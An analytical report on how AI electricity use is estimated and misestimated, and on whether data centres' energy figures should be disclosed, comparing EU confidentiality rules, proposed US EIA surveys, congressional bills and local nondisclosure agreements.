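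In *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, Garland and Heneghan (2026) found that two writers in the *Washington Post* had used a median to estimate a total, which requires the mean. The writers compared a median query with one second of microwave use, then equated 100 questions with heating a burrito.

Garland and Heneghan modelled how far a typical per-prompt figure would underestimate AI energy use at an Australian university with 20,000 students. The most demanding tenth of requests used about 60% of the energy, and one visible prompt can set off several calls to the AI model. As a result, multiplying the typical figure by the number of prompts gives less than a third of the university's modelled use in 2026, and about a fifteenth in a 2030 scenario with many agents. The mix of tasks is their own assumption, and elsewhere in the paper they describe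 the error as a factor of two to six, so the existence of an underestimate is more certain than its size.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), applied an old efficiency figure for chatbots to AI agents. It used 0.2 Wh per chatbot request to estimate the energy use of a billion people with ten agents each, and called the result a back-of-the-envelope calculation. An agent's request usually takes far more energy than a chatbot's. Zeke Hausfather's logs, described earlier, work out at about 12 Wh per model call, 60 times ITU's figure, although the gap is probably smaller for lighter users.

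Mixing figures from different years causes a related confusion. ARI writes that studies' estimates of the energy used by a single query range from 0.24 to 3 Wh "depending on the methodology used". The difference is partly due to method, but the high figure describes ChatGPT in early 2023 and the low one describes Gemini in May 2025, so it also reflects two years of technical progress. A legislator who thinks the whole difference is measurement error would expect a standard method to remove it.

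**Announced projects have been counted as built.** Developers in the United States have announced many data centres with their own gas-fired power plants. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building. If the projects were of similar size and totalled 50 GW, about 10 GW would be under way. Utilities make a milder version of this mistake in their planning forecasts. Wilson, Meyer and colleagues estimated in 2025 that these forecasts overstated five-year data-centre growth by about 25 GW. Duplicate connection requests make such totals even less reliable.

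### Is a rough figure better than none?

Garland and Heneghan defend rough estimates even though their own paper shows how far off such estimates can be. Companies disclose little, and an institution that has to write a budget or a procurement policy can't wait for perfect data. A rough figure can also be compared with later disclosures. De Vries's number was somewhat useful in this way, since Epoch AI could take his method, change the inputs and show which of them mattered.

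This defence works when every figure in the plausible range would lead to the same decision. Garland and Heneghan estimate that their example university's AI use takes 17 MWh a year, with a range of 3 to 47 MWh. The top of that range is about what four or five US households use, so the university can leave chatbots out of its plans for a new substation. It should reconsider if agents become common, because the 2030 scenario goes up to 831 MWh.

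The search calculation passes the same test, because text search couldn't have been the main reason for data centres' growth whether the answer is 0.8 or 9.5 TWh. The IEA went on to say that sales of AI servers were a better basis for a forecast, and EPRI built its scenarios from growth rates, without using the 2.9 Wh figure. There is no sign that the figure led anyone to build a power plant. It harmed public debate instead, by drawing attention to short chatbot answers and away from the uses that need the most electricity.

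The range of estimates is often the problem for a grid planner. EPRI's lowest and highest scenarios for 2030 differ by an average draw of about 24 GW, and a region can't build for both. A single rough number in the middle would only hide that gap. Mills's prediction was worse than no figure at all, because a utility that ignored it and extrapolated from its own sales records would have come much closer to what happened.

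A one-line note wherever de Vries's 2.9 Wh figure appeared would have prevented most of its misuse. Readers needed to know that it was an upper limit for a long ChatGPT answer in early 2023, and that it assumed servers running at full power and left out the energy used for cooling.

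## How much of the data should be public?

A government can leave data centres' electricity figures private, collect them and publish only totals, or publish them site by site. The EU has chosen to publish only totals, and the US statistics agency plans to do the same. Totals work well for national statistics, but a county can learn almost nothing from them about the data centre it is about to get. There is little evidence that publishing annual figures for large sites would harm their operators.

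| Choice | Who sees one site's figures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | The operator and its utility | Most US data centres in 2026 |
| Confidential reports, published totals | Also a government agency | The EU database; Form EIA-872, as proposed |
| Publication by site | Anyone | The Data Center Oversight Act, a bill in the US Congress |
| Disclosure by workload (training, inference, other) | The agency or anyone, depending on the rules | ARI's proposal for EIA |

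### The confidentiality rules

*How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that the EU's 2024 reporting regulation requires the Commission and member states to "keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres". The regulation classes all of this information as commercially sensitive in advance, so officials don't weigh each request for it on its merits.

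The planned A-to-G label is a partial exception. DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026) explains that the draft lifts confidentiality for whatever appears on the label. But a 1 MW server hall and a 100 MW campus can both get a B for PUE, so neighbours can't tell from the grade how much electricity a site uses.

The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018, the US law that would cover Form EIA-872, lets EIA use identifiable answers only for statistical purposes unless the respondent agrees otherwise. Without that agreement, EIA couldn't give one site's form to a state commission or use it to check whether a company had kept a promise.

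EIA does publish data on individual electricity suppliers, including the generators at each power plant, their owners and locations, and each utility's annual sales. A data centre that reports its own gas turbines on Form EIA-860 therefore appears in a public file, though its servers' electricity use would be confidential.

Researchers may be able to see more than the public. EIA has procedures to give vetted outsiders access to confidential microdata, the individual answers behind its statistics. According to PRIA's *EIA Invites Input on Securing Sensitive Energy Data*, applicants for on-site access in Washington must complete training, sign a nondisclosure agreement and affirm US citizenship. EIA expects about 20 applicants a year. If EIA included the data-centre survey in the microdata it shares this way, a researcher could test the Berkeley laboratory's assumptions against data from real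 sites without naming them. A county official deciding on a particular project couldn't use this route, because the access is for statistical work.

### What a total hides and a breakdown reveals

Suppose a state's data centres used 10.0 TWh last year and 10.5 TWh this year, a 5% increase. Their use could have risen from 0.2 to 0.9 TWh in one county and fallen by 0.2 TWh across the rest of the state. That county's average load would have grown by 80 MW, which could require a new substation, but the state total would not show where the growth occurred.

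County totals would solve this only by giving up confidentiality. EIA expects 1,400 forms, and the country has more than 3,000 counties, so most county totals would cover two data centres or fewer. A total for one site is that site's consumption, and if there are two, each operator can subtract its own figure to learn the other's.

Withholding the sensitive figure isn't always enough. If a state's total is 5,000 GWh and EIA publishes 2,600 and 1,500 GWh for two of its three counties with data centres, anyone can calculate that the third used 900 GWh. EIA would have to withhold a second county's figure, even if that county had dozens of operators.

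Breaking the data down by workload would cause the same problem sooner. The 1,400 forms average 28 per state, and dividing them among training, inference and other computing leaves about nine per category. Data centres are concentrated in certain states, so many others would have far fewer. Only a few companies train large models, so a state's training figure might describe just one of them.

Data published under the new federal law on utility reporting could also reveal how much electricity a single customer buys. If a rural utility serves only one data centre, its data-centre sales are that site's purchases. EIA will have to either withhold such figures or accept that some sites' purchases will become public.

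### The operators' case for secrecy

The best argument for treating electricity use as a trade secret is that it can reveal computing capacity. If a rival learned that the 100 MW example campus used 736 GWh in a year with a PUE of 1.2, it could calculate an average IT load of 70 MW. If each accelerator averaged 0.84 kW, including its share of the server's power, the campus would have about 83,000 of them. Hourly figures could also show when new chips arrived and when a long training run started.

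This argument is weaker for an annual total published a year later. A rival would have to guess how busy the chips were, and it can already buy information on data centres. The Congressional Research Service notes that private firms maintain data sets with direct or proxy information, though these have large gaps. The Texas Tribune (2026) counted at least 248 planned data centres in Texas with help from two tracking companies, but found estimates of power use for fewer than half of them.

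In multi-tenant buildings, some of the figures belong to the tenants. DLA Piper reports that the draft EU rules relax the reporting requirements for owners of these buildings, partly because tenants are concerned about confidentiality.

Operators also cite security. In *Public pressure forces Virginia legislature to consider new regulations*, the law firm King & Spalding warns that public information about data centres' locations and capabilities could require extra protection at the sites. Virginia congressmen have filed legislation to protect data centres from attacks, according to News From The States' *Va congressmen file energy cost transparency data center attack protections bills*. But an attacker can find a campus of several large buildings without an energy report. Details of its backup power and protection settings would be more useful to an attacker, and a public energy statistic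 doesn't have to include them.

Cost is a weaker objection. Filing EIA's proposed form would cost about $830 per site, and publishing the answers would add almost nothing. Reporting training and inference separately could cost more, because some operators would have to keep new records.

### The dispute over the European clause

The Commission's first draft of the 2024 regulation, in December 2023, provided for publishing the data in aggregated form. Schmidt and Joyner found that Microsoft and the trade group DIGITALEUROPE, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, then both proposed the same new article, which would make all information on individual sites confidential and exempt it from freedom-of-information requests. The final text of March 2024 contains the article almost word for word. *Copy, paste, govern*, by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, includes a side-by-side comparison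 and identifies a recital with copied wording too.

Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. Their main concern was the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public access to environmental information. One of them, Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam, said authorities should decide case by case what deserves protection. Her objection is strong because the Energy Efficiency Directive already exempts trade secrets from publication, so a blanket rule mainly adds protection for information that isn't a trade secret.

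The Commission said that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal, and an official described the change as a normal response to feedback. Microsoft said it supports more transparency as long as confidential business information stays protected. The origin of the wording shows that the companies wanted more secrecy than the first draft gave them, but not whether the rule is right.

In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to scrap the clause, which they called "unlawful" (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). People close to the Commission say it fears that operators would stop reporting if their figures became public.

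### The case for more disclosure

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to require detailed annual reports from every data centre. Under its June 2026 proposal, the reports would cover IT equipment, cooling, power delivery, on-site generation, and the split between training and inference. ARI argues that planners need to know the split because training and inference load the grid differently. It also cites a 2024 study of 13 major AI data-centre operators, in which only Google had disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware.

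ARI accepts that EIA can anonymise and aggregate the answers before release, and doesn't ask it to publish them by site. This meets much of the operators' objection. However, an annual survey would not record the rapid swings in demand during training, even if it had a training category. ARI's other proposal addresses this by making large loads follow NERC's reliability standards, which would require owners to give grid operators their protection settings, computer models and consumption profiles.

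Senators Warren and Hawley have a purpose that needs figures for each company. On 4 March 2026, seven technology companies signed a White House pledge to "build, bring, or buy" the power their new data centres need. The pledge is voluntary, and the senators argue that neither Congress nor the public has the data to check it. Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Hawley Lead Bipartisan Push For Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists what they want EIA to collect and share:

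- hourly, annual and peak consumption
- prices paid, upfront payments and deposits
- the consumption of AI servers compared with general cloud computing
- the cost of grid upgrades and how customers share it

Suppose a company's new sites draw 2,000 MW at the peak and it has added 1,500 MW of dependable generation. The company is 500 MW short of its pledge, but a national total would not show the shortfall. The confidentiality law would also stop EIA from using the company's form to enforce the pledge. The survey proposed in November would improve national statistics but would not serve the senators' main purpose. To serve that purpose, EIA would need to collect at least some of the data without promising confidentiality, as it does for power plants.

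Representative Eugene Vindman, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Data Center Oversight Act on 29 October 2026. Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*, reports that EIA would have to collect and publish "comprehensive information" on existing and proposed data centres. Operators would disclose:

- who owns the site
- its energy and water use
- any supply costs that could fall on other utility customers
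- any nondisclosure agreements with public officials
- whether union workers helped build it
- whether it is within 1,000 feet of a school, national park, hospital or home

Vindman wants Virginians to know who is building in their communities and whether the costs end up on their bills. That requires information on each site. Some of that information is hard for an operator to supply, since the cost passed on to other customers depends on the utility's accounts and the regulator's decisions.

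The maximum fine for missing, incomplete or misleading reports is $1 million a day. One day's maximum would exceed a 1 MW site's yearly electricity bill of about $920,000, but would be just over 1% of the roughly $74 million a year that the 100 MW campus would pay at the same price. A fine that scaled with the site's size would deter large operators without threatening small ones.

Two other bills from July 2026 differ in whether reporting would be mandatory. Senator Mark Warner's bill would require large data centres to publicly report their energy, water, emissions and backup generation (Sherfinski, 2026, *Data Center Bill Would Reveal Energy and Water Use, Incentivize Efficiency*). Representative Hillary Scholten's would create an annual voluntary survey with published results (PRIA, *Data Center Resource Disclosure Act*). Judging by the response to EIA's earlier voluntary pilot, Scholten's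 survey could easily miss most of the industry. All three bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in January 2027.

### Nondisclosure agreements with local officials

Federal reports about past consumption would do little to help a county that can't find out what a developer plans to build. Developers often ask local governments to sign nondisclosure agreements, which stop officials from telling the public about a proposed project. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre had such an agreement, according to AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development*. The institute wants Congress to prohibit these agreements for large development projects.

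*Why it's so hard to find information about Texas data centers* (Goldenstein and Foxhall, 2026) reports that developers in Texas can also use shell companies to hide the details of their deals. At least 34 counties have asked the state to make more information available. One county commissioner told The Texas Tribune that nobody had presented anything about a local project to the county government, and that perhaps nobody was required to.

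A developer has a legitimate reason for secrecy while buying land, since sellers would raise their prices if they knew who the buyer was. That reason no longer applies once the developer owns the site or has an option to buy it. A law could make nondisclosure agreements expire at that point, before the local government votes on the project.

Virginia legislators have considered a narrower rule. Cardinal News' *New governor could see new versions of old bills* (2026) describes HB 496, a bill that would require new data centres to disclose their expected water use and would ban any agreement that prevents its publication. The same approach would work for peak power demand, which matters most for new lines and substations.

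### Have the predicted harms and benefits appeared?

The Commission's fear that publishing the figures would reduce reporting is hard to test, because it has never published them. Even with the figures kept confidential, only 36% of eligible sites reported in the first round, and Schmidt and Joyner add that the Commission considered only 80% of the data accurate and reliable. Fines and checks would probably affect the response rate more than confidentiality does.

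Few developers disclose project information when disclosure is voluntary. ERCOT required information on 433 projects for the Texas audit but asked developers for permission to publish it. The information includes water use, electricity demand and noise, according to *ERCOT wants data centers to publicly disclose project details* (Foxhall, 2026). By 3 December 2026, developers of only six projects had agreed to publication, according to *Texas makes it harder to track where new data centers are* (Skinner, 2026). After some developers raised security concerns, ERCOT also decided to publish each project's county instead of its coordinates.

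One of the few real tests of publishing a site's figures took place in The Dalles, Oregon. In 2021 the city went to court to keep *The Oregonian* newspaper from getting records of how much water Google's data centres there used, which Google considered a trade secret. The city dropped the case in late 2022 and released the figures, which showed that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water. Google kept expanding there and now publishes annual water use for its individual sites. The example covers only one company, and water use reveals less about computing than electricity use does, but it is evidence against the claim that such figures must stay secret.

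Developers may have more to fear from local opposition than from competitors. Edwards notes that developers abandoned a huge project in Prince William County, Virginia, after residents and environmental groups opposed it. Publishing more about planned sites could lead to more abandoned projects. That would hurt developers, but public consultation is meant to give residents a chance to object, so the risk of opposition is a poor reason to keep the figures from residents.

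Most of the evidence that disclosure changes planning comes from reports to regulators and grid operators. Texas made its audit a condition for projects to advance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas imposes new audit requirement for data center projects*, and PJM accepted a higher figure for the power drawn by AEP's data centres based on the utility's own records. Neither case required the data to be made public.

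Published totals may have had some influence too. Maryland's consumer advocate could challenge the utilities' combined requests only because the totals were public. It did so before PJM cut its forecast, and it didn't need figures for any single data centre. However, PJM was already reviewing those requests, so the criticism may not have caused the cuts.
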